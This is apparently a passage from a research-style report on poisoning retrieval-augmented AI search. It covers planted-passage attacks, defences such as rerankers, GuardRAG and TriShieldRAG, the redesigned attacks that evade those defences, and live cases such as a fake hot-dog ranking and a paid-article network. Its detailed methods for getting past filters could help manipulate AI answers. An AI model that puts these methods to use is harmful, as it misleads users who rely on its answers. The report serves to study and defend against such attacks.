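The experiments used 100 questions from each of three public datasets to test four small open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each model received the five highest-ranked passages.

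| Dataset | Genuine passages searched | ToxicRAG success | PoisonedRAG success, one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 86–91% | 30–46% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 74–80% | 22–46% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 61–63% | 34–43% |

The ranges run from the least to the most susceptible model. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG ranked a planted passage first for 90% of the questions, while ToxicRAG did so for only 47%. ToxicRAG still succeeded at least about twice as often, so a top rank isn't enough to make an attack work.

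The highest success rates come from a very artificial setting. The full Natural Questions collection has about 2.7 million passages, but the researchers searched only those linked to their 100 questions and added 100 planted ones. Nearly half of the searchable passages were therefore planted, and each question had little more than one genuine passage to support the right answer, fewer than a web search would normally find.

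The MS-MARCO result is lower but more informative about the models. Planted passages made up only about 1% of that collection, and at least one reached the model for 66% of the questions. Dividing the success rate by this exposure rate gives a success rate of roughly 92–95% when a planted passage reached the model. The exposure rate includes planted passages meant for other questions, so the success rate when the model received the one meant for its question may be even higher. The model usually received at most one planted passage among its five, so it gave the false answer despite having four other passages, though not all of those four necessarily contained the right answer.

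ToxicRAG's lead over other attacks is less certain. It beat the best of them by at most 11 percentage points, and each figure comes from one run. In another run with what appear to be the same settings, its success rate against Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions was 71%, compared with 88% in the main test. The researchers tested no defences, and they assumed the attacker knew the exact question and could add text to the collection. They used the same DeepSeek model to write the passages and to judge whether the attack succeeded.

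### Can a model weigh the evidence?

Content poisoning may survive better training against injections because RAG is meant to supply information that is missing from a model's training data or has changed since. Retrieval lets a model report a restaurant that opened last week or a minister who resigned this morning. To do this, the model must sometimes accept a retrieved passage over what it learned in training. If a planted passage looks genuine, the model is likely to accept it for the same reason, even if it reliably ignores instructions in retrieved text.

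A model doesn't have to accept every passage it retrieves. It can check whether the source is reliable, whether other sources agree, and whether the claim fits what it learned in training.

A made-up calculation shows where this could help. Suppose a model's background knowledge favors Greg Wise over Hugh Grant by 99 to 1, and a passage naming Grant is five times as likely to exist if Grant is the right answer as if Wise is. One such passage changes the odds to 99 to 5, so the model should still answer Wise. Three independent passages would change them to 99 to 125, which slightly favors Grant. But if one person wrote all three, they should count as little more than one. With an invented restaurant, the model may start at even odds, and one such passage would make the claim five times as likely to be true as false.

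Models do not carry out this calculation step by step, but some results fit it. In the ETH test, real camera brands started well ahead of the invented ones. STORM never repeated the planted recommendation of BananaCoin, in a field whose leading names were probably in the model's training data. In the live tests in Shanghai, rates were also much higher for invented subjects than for an established debate. The best evidence is from *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice and GPT-5.4-mini almost never did. Both results are hard to explain if models just repeat whatever they retrieve.

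But Gemini 3 Flash did much worse in the same study, and models in other tests went against their own background knowledge. In the Vis-Poison experiments, a group of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up most of their correct answers after seeing an edited picture. Those models had only background knowledge to check the picture against, and trusting pictures is probably reasonable in general. The research agents in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* could consult other sources, yet they often accepted the claims of a single misleading document.

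Models also tend to judge sources less well than they judge facts. Nestaas and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often preferred text that closely matched the question, and their own results on Bing are consistent with it. A close match is little evidence of who wrote a page or why. A model might do better if it learned to prefer sources with a good record, but it would then neglect some small websites and forum threads that hold the only first-hand information.

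Agreement between sources is most useful for simple facts. Nestaas and colleagues discuss a design in which separate models answer from separate groups of pages and the system combines their answers. This could work for the name of a president, which most pages would get right, but it is less clear how it would work for choosing the best camera, because honest sources disagree. The Fudan team's $14 purchase also showed that agreement is cheap to fake.

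The reply is therefore strongest when a capable model already has information about the subject or the search returns many genuine pages about it, and weakest for a new product, a local business or an obscure drug, where one planted comment may be most of the evidence. Better models can reduce this weakness by not recommending a name that appears in only one place, but they would then also miss a good restaurant that only one person has reviewed.

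## Filters, rerankers and the attacks redesigned to pass them

Operators of AI search systems can add software that ranks planted text lower, removes it before the answering model reads it, or tests how much an answer depends on it. Researchers published several such defences in 2026, most with very low attack success rates. Those rates usually come from tests against attacks that predate the defence, and they can rise steeply when someone redesigns the attack.

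### Training the retriever

A retriever ranks passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's, whether or not the passages are true. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tried to train a retriever to rank false passages lower. They had a language model write false versions of 30% of the genuine passages by adding made-up facts, reversing a key fact or inserting a faulty step of reasoning. For each of these, they trained the retriever to reduce

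loss = max(0, similarity(question, false passage) − similarity(question, genuine passage) + 0.2)

If the genuine passage has a similarity of 0.70 and the false one 0.65, the loss is 0.15, and training pushes the two apart. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. For the other 70%, the researchers replaced the false passage with a randomly chosen clean one.

Training produces an ordinary retriever, so this defence adds no computation per question afterwards, but it achieved little. The attacker could add passages to the collection but could not change the models or the questions. With 10% poisoning on Natural Questions, training lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%. With 5% poisoning, the rate was higher with the trained retriever (9.1%) than without it (6.1%). Each test had between 33 and 190 questions that an attack could affect, so these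 differences amount to at most about six questions and may be due to chance.

The false passages in training and testing also came from the same three kinds of rewriting, and the researchers don't claim that the retriever would recognise other kinds. The Sol Azteca comment would be difficult for it to recognise, because the comment isn't a corrupted copy of a genuine passage.

### Reranking

A reranker might take the 100 passages that a retriever found and keep the best five. It processes the question and each passage together, which is slower than comparing their embeddings but better at detecting passages that repeat the question without fitting it naturally into the text.

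An ordinary reranker defends well against older attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained one on 1,000 examples, none of them attacks, and tested it on 500 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted passages per question. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers, the reranker cut the success rate of PoisonedRAG from 72.6% to 34.8%. It cut the success rate of CorruptRAG, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, from 85.8% to 3.0%. Without an attack, the reranker raised accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%.

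Some of this protection came from adding the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, which removed the advantage of planted passages that already contained it. Many commercial systems already use a reranker, so this defence may add little overhead. It fails when a false passage reads like a good answer, because the reranker cannot independently check the facts.

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a reranker for manipulated pages that contain no false statements. Their attacker has no control over the search or the models, but rewrites one page so that AI systems are more likely to cite it. The rewrite leaves the page's facts unchanged, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

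GEO Defender receives ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten, and passes five of them on. Its developers trained an add-on for a small existing reranker with 36 examples. The add-on learned to rank both the original page and another honest page above the rewritten version. Training also discouraged changes to the relative order of the honest pages.

When GPT-5.5 wrote the answers, the reranker alone reduced attack success from 45.45% to 10.06%. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, so the measure is closer to a citation rate than a mention rate. Some answers would have used the page without the rewrite, so the attack did not cause the whole 45.45%.

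For the same reason, a rate of 10.06% suggests that the reranker may well push a rewritten page below the position its original version would have had. Li and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate GEO uses the same methods and differs only in intent. A restaurant that paid an agency to improve a truthful page could therefore disappear from answers. The researchers found that answers continued to use honest pages, but nobody had rewritten those pages for the test.

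### Filtering groups of similar passages

An attacker who plants several passages for one question usually makes them all support the same answer, so the passages tend to resemble each other. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses that resemblance to find them.

GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates. It groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings and gives each group a score:

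suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of passages + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

Suppose five planted passages have a relevance of 0.8 and an average distance of 0.2. With natural logarithms, their score is about 7.2. Three genuine passages with the same relevance but an average distance of 0.4 score about 2.8. GuardRAG removes the highest-scoring group if it has at least three passages, and sends everything else to the answering model.

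The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted passages per question. The attacker knew the questions and could know the retriever's internal parameters, but not those of the answering model. With the filter in place, the standard version of PoisonedRAG had an average success rate across six answering models of 4.0% on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO. Without a defence, the rates were between 23% and 40% for GPT-4o and between 77% and 87% for Llama 2 13B. A version of PoisonedRAG that used the retriever's parameters succeeded more often on MS-MARCO, at 16.2% with the filter.

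GuardRAG needs no extra calls to a language model. It took 7.7 seconds per question on the researchers' hardware, faster than two of the three competing defences they timed. Its main drawback is that it removes some honest passages that agree with each other. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages and no planted text, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the honest passages and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%.

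In one example, the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted passages named Montgomery County, and four genuine ones supported the correct answer, Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine in one group and deleted it, leaving only a page about apartments for rent. The model still answered correctly, presumably from its training, but it had no evidence left to cite.

GuardRAG would also normally miss a single planted passage, such as a lone forum comment, because it doesn't form a group of three. The filter could even remove a tight group of honest passages and keep the comment. It is therefore much better suited to stopping a campaign with many similar posts than the attack in which Zhang and colleagues added one sentence to a Reddit thread.

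### Checking whether the answer is stable

Kumar and colleagues' other defence does work on a single planted passage. The system first answers with all the retrieved passages, then answers again with each passage left out in turn. If leaving out one passage changes the answer a lot, or makes the model more certain, that passage is suspect. Its score is

suspicion = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty

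The second term counts only if uncertainty falls. The system removes the passage with the highest score and answers from the rest.

Suppose a model is asked who played Mr. Willoughby in *Sense and Sensibility*. One planted passage names Hugh Grant, four genuine ones name Greg Wise, and the model answers Grant. Removing the planted passage changes the answer to Wise, so that passage gets a high score. The answer stays the same when any one of the other passages is removed, so the system can identify the planted passage without being given the right answer.

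If two planted passages name Grant, leaving out either one doesn't change the answer, because the other remains. Both therefore get low scores. Kumar and colleagues describe this as the main known weakness of their method. They propose removing passages one at a time and repeating the test, but have not measured how well that works.

No attack succeeded in any completed test with this check. Without a defense, though, attacks had succeeded at most 10.1% of the time, and the tests used few questions, with one run per setting. If no attack succeeds on 33 questions, the true rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. With 190 questions, it could be as high as about 1.6%. The researchers also did not test PoisonedRAG.

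The check needs one model call for each passage plus one for the original answer, so five passages require six calls instead of one. It can also remove an honest passage that contains the only correct information, because leaving that passage out changes the answer too.

It is least suitable for recommendations. The researchers exclude questions that have several reasonable answers, because those answers can vary even when nobody has planted anything. If someone asks for Mexican restaurants in Austin, each honest review might add a different name, so leaving out any of them could change the list. Yet sellers have an obvious reason to plant text that targets these questions.

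### Guidance for the answering model

An operator can also tell the answering model how to judge its sources, but a general warning works poorly. When Li and colleagues added a fixed instruction to scrutinise possibly manipulated sources, average attack success across five models fell only from 50.32% to 46.98%. The instruction had a larger effect on GPT-5.5, but partly because the model used fewer sources of any kind.

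GEO Defender gives the answering model more detailed guidance. During development, another model compared answers that had avoided the rewritten page with answers that had used it or had rejected too many honest pages. It turned the differences into written rules, including signs of manipulation and reasons to keep a page that only looks suspicious. The answering model receives these rules with the question and the selected pages, and writes its answer in a single call with a longer prompt than usual.

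This guidance alone reduced attack success on GPT-5.5 to 10.39%, but it also reduced the use of honest pages to 78% of the level without an attack, compared with 90% under attack with no defence. With the reranker and guidance together, attack success was 5.03% on GPT-5.5 and averaged 6.20% across all five models.

These results also give a rough test of whether the two layers fail independently. On GPT-5.5, the reranker let through 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the guidance let through 23%. If the layers failed independently, together they would let through about 5% of those attacks, and the overall success rate would be 2.3%. The measured rate was more than twice that, so some pages that got past one layer were probably more likely than average to get past the other.

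The researchers tested GEO Defender against seven rewriting methods, four of which they had left out of training, and it gave substantial protection against those four too. This is good evidence that it does more than memorise particular methods. But all seven came from earlier work, so their designers had no chance to study GEO Defender. The guidance also depends on the model recognising signs of manipulation in a page's text, and a page that resembles ordinary good writing would contain few such signs.

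### When the attacker knows about the defence

Some researchers have redesigned attacks to get past a defence. The table compares these attacks with PoisonedRAG, an older attack that didn't take the defence into account.

| Defence and dataset | Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Reranker, Natural Questions | Redesigned, no access to the reranker | 91.8% | 63.0% |
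| Reranker, Natural Questions | Redesigned, with access to the reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 77.0% | 6.0% |
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | Redesigned with feedback from GuardRAG | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 79% | 1% |
| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | Redesigned to pass the first layer | 56% | 62% |
| TriShieldRAG, HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 89% | 10% |
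| TriShieldRAG, HotpotQA | Redesigned to pass the first layer | 86% | 85% |

The three defences performed very differently. GuardRAG still stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, even when the attacker could see how it responded to different passages. Against a weaker attacker, who only split the planted passages into two groups, 6.0% of attacks succeeded. The attacker who could see GuardRAG's responses chose five passages from only 15 candidates, so a longer search might succeed more often.

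Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) also give reason for caution about this kind of filter in *Divide and Doubt*. They tested more varied sets of planted passages against eight defences, not including GuardRAG, without using feedback from the defences. Their attack's advantage over earlier ones was largest against defences that look for clusters or for conflicts between passages.

The reranker also reduced the redesigned attack's success rate from 91.8% to 63.0% when the attacker had no access to it, but the older results alone would have led readers to expect much lower rates. When the attacker had access to the reranker, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions with only one planted passage per question.

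Yang and colleagues also tested their attacks against two defences more elaborate than the reranker. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, barely changed the 62.4% success rate of the attack without access. TrustRAG, which groups passages and has a model assess them, lowered it to 36.0%. The time needed for 100 questions rose from about 3 minutes to 25 with RobustRAG and 17 with TrustRAG. The researchers had not redesigned their attacks for either system, so an adaptive attacker could succeed more often.

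### Three layers that failed together

Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the clearest failure, that of their own system, in *TriShieldRAG*. They built the system so that an attacker would have to get past three separate layers. The first screens each document before it enters the collection. The second reranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, based partly on how well they agree with each other. The third has three models from different companies answer the question and compares their answers.

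The first layer provided almost all the protection against PoisonedRAG, stopping the attack on 99 of 100 questions. The designers then tried the mildest adaptive attack they could think of. They changed the formatting of the documents but not the wording of the false passages, and they never queried the system. The first layer missed all 500 reformatted documents.

The remaining layers did not make up for this. Compared with using no defence, the full system did no better on HotpotQA and 6 percentage points worse on Natural Questions. The planted passages supported the same claim in similar words, so the second layer ranked them above the genuine ones. When the three models disagreed, the system dropped the passage it rated least trustworthy, which by then was often a genuine one, and queried the models again.

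Using three models didn't help much because they all read the same passages. The researchers tested this by varying how many of the five passages were planted. The attack succeeded 13% of the time with one planted passage, 60% with three and 99% with five. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the models was 0.94 when no passages were planted and 0.96 when all five were. High agreement therefore showed that the passages were consistent with each other, which can also be true when a single attacker wrote them all.

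On several questions, Claude gave the right answer or noted that the passages contradicted each other, but the two smaller models outvoted it. This layer also made answering each question up to six times as expensive. Even without an attack, it discarded an honest passage in 11 of 100 questions because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

These results show only that a second layer adds little if the same attack defeats both layers or if both depend on the same corrupted evidence. Generating separate answers, as RobustRAG does, is one way to reduce that dependence, though it did little against Yang and colleagues' attack. GuardRAG and the answer-stability check might complement each other better, since GuardRAG needs several similar passages and the stability check works best when there is only one. Nobody has tested that combination against an adaptive attacker.

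### Why a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, redesigned attacks for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The redesigned attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates near zero. The study covers instructions, not false claims, but the same problem affects tests of content poisoning.

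A test with a fixed set of attacks measures an average:

fixed-set result = average success of attacks chosen before the defence existed

An attacker who can adapt needs only one attack that works:

adaptive result = highest success of any attack the attacker can find and afford

These numbers can differ widely. If a test used 100 planted pages that all contained the same unusual phrase, a filter that deletes pages with that phrase would reduce their success rate to zero. But if the attack didn't need the phrase, the attacker could leave it out and succeed as often as before.

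Designers can create this gap unintentionally when they adjust a defence until it stops the attacks they have, because the easiest way to do that may be to detect a feature those attacks happen to share. Running the same test on more questions won't reveal the problem. Mohanty and colleagues measured 1% attack success on Natural Questions, with no variation between runs. That estimate was precise for PoisonedRAG, but it didn't predict the 62% that followed.

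Testing a defence on attacks left out of its training, as Li and colleagues did, is better, but the test still isn't adaptive because the attacker doesn't know the defence.

Success rates also need to be reported with how much the attacker knows. The attacker in *ShieldRAG* (2026), a defence published in November, can add documents to the collection and understands in general how retrieval and answering work. This attacker has more access to the collection than a web publisher but knows less than the attacker who received feedback from GuardRAG, so success rates against ShieldRAG and GuardRAG aren't interchangeable.

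### What it costs to adapt

Defenders can fairly object that not every laboratory bypass is a practical attack, because real attackers have limited time and access and risk discovery. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power and say they are not studying how hard any particular defence is to break. A defence that someone can eventually defeat may still stop most marketers who want a quick mention.

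The need for access probably gives some protection, because an ordinary publisher sees only the answers and citations, not which passages a filter removed. A new post may also take a day or more to appear in those answers and citations. The attacker who got past GuardRAG 23% of the time had much more direct feedback.

Secrecy helps less when an attack carries over from one system to another. On HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues' attack succeeded 65.8% of the time against a reranker it had not been designed for, and 68.0% of the time when it had been designed for that reranker. An attacker could therefore test text on a public reranker before publishing it. Even the version that used no reranker succeeded 63.0% of the time on Natural Questions.

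Redesigning an attack to get past a filter can also weaken it. With no defence in place, the attack redesigned for TriShieldRAG succeeded 56% of the time on Natural Questions, compared with 79% for the original. Against the full system, the redesign raised success from 1% to 62%. On HotpotQA, it lowered undefended success by only 3 percentage points. Another defence might force a change that weakens the attack more.

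Layered defenses can raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. If two layers each let through 30% of planted pages and fail independently, 9% get past both, and an attacker needs about 11 attempts on average for one success. If the same pages get past both layers, 30% still get through, and the attacker needs only three or four attempts.

Eleven attempts would cost only about $12 at the rate charged by the vendor the Fudan team hired, which was $14 for 13 posts. Time and visibility would be bigger obstacles, because the attacker has to wait for each result and repeated posts give moderators more to notice. Defences that force an attacker to post more often or use more accounts could therefore be worth having even if each one is imperfect.

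Attackers also have to weigh the effort of getting past a filter against the reward. A snack shop may not bother to study the filter. A company that sells an expensive supplement has more reason to do so, as does an agency that can reuse one method for many clients.

### Test collections and the live web

In some ways, these experiments make attacks look easier than they are on the live web. The attackers usually knew the exact question and could place several passages for it in the collection, and nobody deleted those passages. On the web, an attacker has to guess the question, get past moderators who may delete the text or ban the account, and wait for a search engine to index the page.

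The collections range in size from the ten pages GEO Defender chose from to the 8.8 million web passages in the full version of MS-MARCO. Kumar and colleagues' Natural Questions set had 1,000 samples. Even the largest are fixed, unlike a live search index, which changes all the time.

The type of question is a more important difference than size. Most of the questions in these datasets have one short, correct answer, such as a county or an actor's name, so success is easy to measure and honest passages tend to give the same answer. Questions about the best restaurant or vacuum cleaner have no such answer, and none of the defences aimed at false passages has been shown to work on them. GEO Defender is closer to ordinary AI search because it uses web pages and measures which sources an answer uses, but its attacker doesn't add false claims.

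The test collections may also understate the harm a filter would do to honest publishers. On the live web, news sites reprint the same agency story and shops copy manufacturers' descriptions. Removing exact copies would deal with some of this, but honest pages that paraphrase a common source, which GuardRAG handled worst, can still look like a coordinated campaign.

Planted text is also rarer on most topics than in these tests, where nearly every question was under attack. When nothing was planted, GuardRAG's group filter removed an average of 0.8 passages per question, not counting near-duplicates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real questions have five planted passages each. Even if the filter caught all 50, it would remove about 790 legitimate passages from the other 990 questions. Many of those removals would do no harm, because other pages contain the same information. But for a question about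 a little-known business, the removed pages could be the only good ones.

On the live web, both sides can also adjust after seeing the results. Most of these tests finalize the planted passages before the system answers, whereas a publisher can edit a page that failed and try again the next day. An operator can change a filter without announcing it, so an attack that works one week may stop working the next.

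## What search companies changed and how manipulation continued

Search companies rarely explain how they filter AI answers, so the public record of 2026 is mainly what journalists, prosecutors and researchers observed from outside.

### The hot-dog test

In February, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether one page on an ordinary website could change AI answers. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that this practice was widespread among companies. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic, and ranked himself first based on the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that the others on the list were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to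 take part.

Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking. The Gemini app and AI Overviews copied his text almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim. This simple content poisoning used a false claim in plain text, with no instructions.

He also chose an easy target. Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic, so his page had no competition. Germain's commercial examples involve questions that people do ask. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies they recommended. Another answer repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. These cases are more worrying than the hot dog example, but Germain picked them because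 they had worked, so they don't show how many similar attempts fail.

### Corrected answers and a second page

Google and OpenAI told Germain they knew about the problem and were working on it. After his story came out, Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question, and Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. Further questions produced an account of fabricated blog posts that had tricked AI systems. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of other reporters. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, linked to his article and dismissed the claim as false.

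Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had caught on. They may have changed something, but by then the web also contained articles explaining the hoax. A system that retrieved those articles could correct its answer without any change to its software. ChatGPT's links to follow-up posts and the overview's description of the trick both fit this explanation.

Germain had planted another page on his site, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. The host of his Scientific American interview searched for the subject while they were recording, after the BBC had published his story. Google's overview presented his invented officers as real, including a Portland sergeant who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. Germain had used the same method on the same website for his hot-dog page, and the main difference was that the hula-hooping page had received much less publicity. Any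 fix Google had made for the hot-dog answer did not extend to the hula-hooping page.

### Why Germain's site worked and a new blog did not

Liu and colleagues put 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog and got no citation within a week. Germain succeeded with one page in one day. Both tests used small independent websites, but they differed in several other ways, so the results may not contradict each other.

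| Factor | Germain's page | WordPress posts | Likely effect (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain history | Existing personal site | Self-hosted blog of unknown age | Helped Germain if the blog was new |
| Links from other sites | Unknown | Unknown | Probably helped Germain, since other sites often link to a working journalist's site |
| Topic | An invented contest that nobody else had covered | A real travel destination, with a competing article on a favored site | Helped Germain a lot |
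| Publicity | BBC story came after the first AI answers | None known | Cannot explain the first answers |

The most important difference is probably topic. Germain's page was the only source on its subject, while the researchers designed their travel articles in conflicting pairs, so the blog posts competed with the team's own article on a site that AI search already favored. A service that found both had a reason to choose that article over the blog post.

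Domain history may also have mattered. Google generally assumes that a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain, so an article on an established site may start with an advantage over one on a blog created for an experiment, even if the established site gets little traffic. Nobody has published a comparison of the same article on an old domain and a new one, which would settle the question.

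Publicity better explains a later result. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article about a later contest she had won in Paris. The AI answer still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC story and several blog posts had repeated his claim, though the BBC story explained that it was false. If he is right, reporting on a planted claim can help it outrank a newer one.

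The tests also measured different things. Germain needed only one striking answer to make his point, while the Shanghai team asked a set list of questions on ten services. Press reports are likely to overrepresent successes, because a reporter whose planted page had no effect would probably not have had a story.

### Google's spam policy

On 15 May, Google changed the opening definition in its spam policies. It had defined spam as web content designed to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems "in order to rank highly". The new definition covers techniques for getting content featured prominently, and one of its examples is "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

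This wording suits AI search better because AI Overviews often cite pages that do not rank highly in ordinary results. The policy covers only Google Search, not ChatGPT or Perplexity.

Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification that the policies apply to all of Google Search. Ten days later, Ticong (2026) reported in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* that Google said it was already enforcing these rules. If so, the rules already covered Germain's article in February, and Google's systems missed it. The new wording by itself gives no reason to expect those systems to catch similar articles in future.

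Google looks for violations with automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. In April, Google had also said it might act against a site based on spam reports from the public. On the same day as the policy change, it published a guide to optimising pages for its AI features, so it accepts some forms of GEO.

The policy describes some kinds of planting well. It bans hidden text, masses of unoriginal pages made to influence rankings, and "doorway" pages built for narrow sets of similar searches. In the spring, Google had also warned against self-serving listicles, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). These articles rank the products in a category and put the author's own at or near the top.

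The Sol Azteca comment is harder to fit into these categories. Google's example of comment spam contains a link, and the planted sentence has none. Google's rule against placing outside content on a site to exploit that site's ranking exempts forums and comment sections. Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, so it could still treat the comment as a violation. But its stated penalties are to lower or remove pages, which would also make the genuine advice in the thread harder to find. Only Reddit or the thread's moderators could delete the comment alone.

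### An alleged romance fraud

In August, federal prosecutors charged two men with wire fraud and conspiracy, alleging that they took about $1.3 million from women who believed they were investing it (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). Investigators have identified 26 victims. One of the men allegedly met most of them through dating apps and often posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player. The law presumes both men innocent.

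According to court documents quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online, but because of his false social media posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated" that he played for the 49ers. Citing the Los Angeles Times, Harrison Dupré adds that the man had posted screenshots of an AI overview describing him as a wide receiver for the team.

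The headline's word "poisoned" goes further than the quoted passage. In the passage, investigators allege that he lied about himself on social media and that AI systems picked up the lies. They do not allege there that he wrote the posts to change AI answers, though the screenshots suggest that he noticed the effect and used it.

The alleged harm arises when a woman who doubts a man's story searches his name for an independent source. If Google's overview relies on his own profiles, it repeats his account in a neutral tone and seems to confirm what he told her.

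The only indication of how often this happened is the word "occasionally." The alleged fraud began in February 2022, but the quoted passage gives no dates for the false answers, so it is unclear from this case whether they continued after Google's policy change.

### A network of paid articles

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for the months after May in *GEOHUNTER*, a study of a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for paying clients. The $14 purchase in Shanghai documented one sale of this kind, but they tried to map the whole network and then looked for its articles in AI answers.

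The researchers began by paying a GEO vendor for two articles about a company they had invented, which revealed two of the accounts that publish such work. They searched for the other clients named in those accounts' articles and examined every account that had written about them. They counted an account as part of the network if it was still active in 2025 or later and showed at least one sign of coordination: writing about several clients, sharing a title with another account, or covering a client within a day of at least two other accounts. They then repeated the process with client names from the new accounts.

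They identified 3,755 accounts on Bilibili (a video site that also hosts articles), Baidu's Baijiahao and 360kuai. They studied 1,985 of these in detail and classified 466,357 articles from those accounts as paid promotion. They had bought two of the articles and inferred that the rest were paid for, mostly using software that analyzed titles and the accounts' histories.

The manual check of accounts is weak evidence that the rule can tell network accounts from ordinary ones. A person reviewed 72 accounts, and 92.3% of those the rule had accepted belonged to the network. But accepting all 72 would have been right 90.3% of the time, because 65 of them belonged to the network. The rule also accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well it excludes such accounts. They also estimate that their searches found only about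 two thirds of the reachable network accounts on Bilibili.

The timing of the articles is stronger evidence of coordination. For the typical smaller client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account posted about the client, another account did too, compared with 29.4% expected by chance. Of the Bilibili articles that reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, 49% did so within an hour. The network accounts on Bilibili had a median of nine followers, so their owners were presumably writing for search engines and AI systems. Most of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, but 17% of those for smaller clients were about health products and 14% were about financial services.

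In October, the team put ten buyer questions to nine AI assistants and traced the pages they cited. It used three standards for attributing pages to the network. The strictest counted only pages by known network accounts, the middle one added likely copies on other sites, and the broadest added any page that named the network's client, including genuine news coverage. For a separate set of 14 questions, the team recorded how often answers named the client and a leading brand in the same category. The table shows results for six of the nine assistants.

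| Assistant | Cited pages | Strict | With likely copies | Broad | Client named | Leading brand named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 338 | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Gemini | 164 | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 134 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 160 | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| Google AI Mode | 76 | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| DeepSeek | 108 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

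Across all nine assistants, the network's share of cited pages was 4.5%, 7.2% or 20%, depending on the level. Five months after the policy change, Google's two products were still citing pages that appear to come from the network. But the counts at the middle level were small, about five pages for AI Overviews and four for AI Mode. A few of the matches across the study were also genuine news reports. The questions followed Chinese article titles, and the team set Google's location to Hong Kong, so the results are weak evidence about answers in English. The ChatGPT figures come from versions of GPT-4o accessed through an API and may not match the current app.

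Answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands 68%. Nobody knows how much of the 52% is due to the network's paid articles, because the clients are real companies, some with genuine coverage, that assistants might have named anyway. The 68% shows only how often assistants name a well-known competitor.

Some results suggest that buying more articles has a limited effect, since clients that had published more were not named more often. The category mattered far more. Clients appeared in 79–100% of answers in five categories and at most 17% in four others. In the first set of questions, answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15% of the time otherwise. This could be because the pages influenced the answers, or because well-known clients appear in more pages and more answers.

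A distinctive phrase is easier to trace than a company's name. A group of 188 accounts published 1,185 articles about one client, a bicycle maker, and many of the articles described the industry as having "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Baidu's Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of its three answers, and Gemini repeated it too. Google's AI Overview instead named an established competitor as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion. Assistants also did fairly well when asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable. Of 25 answers, 19 mentioned that regulators had penalised the company, even though the network had published articles defending it.

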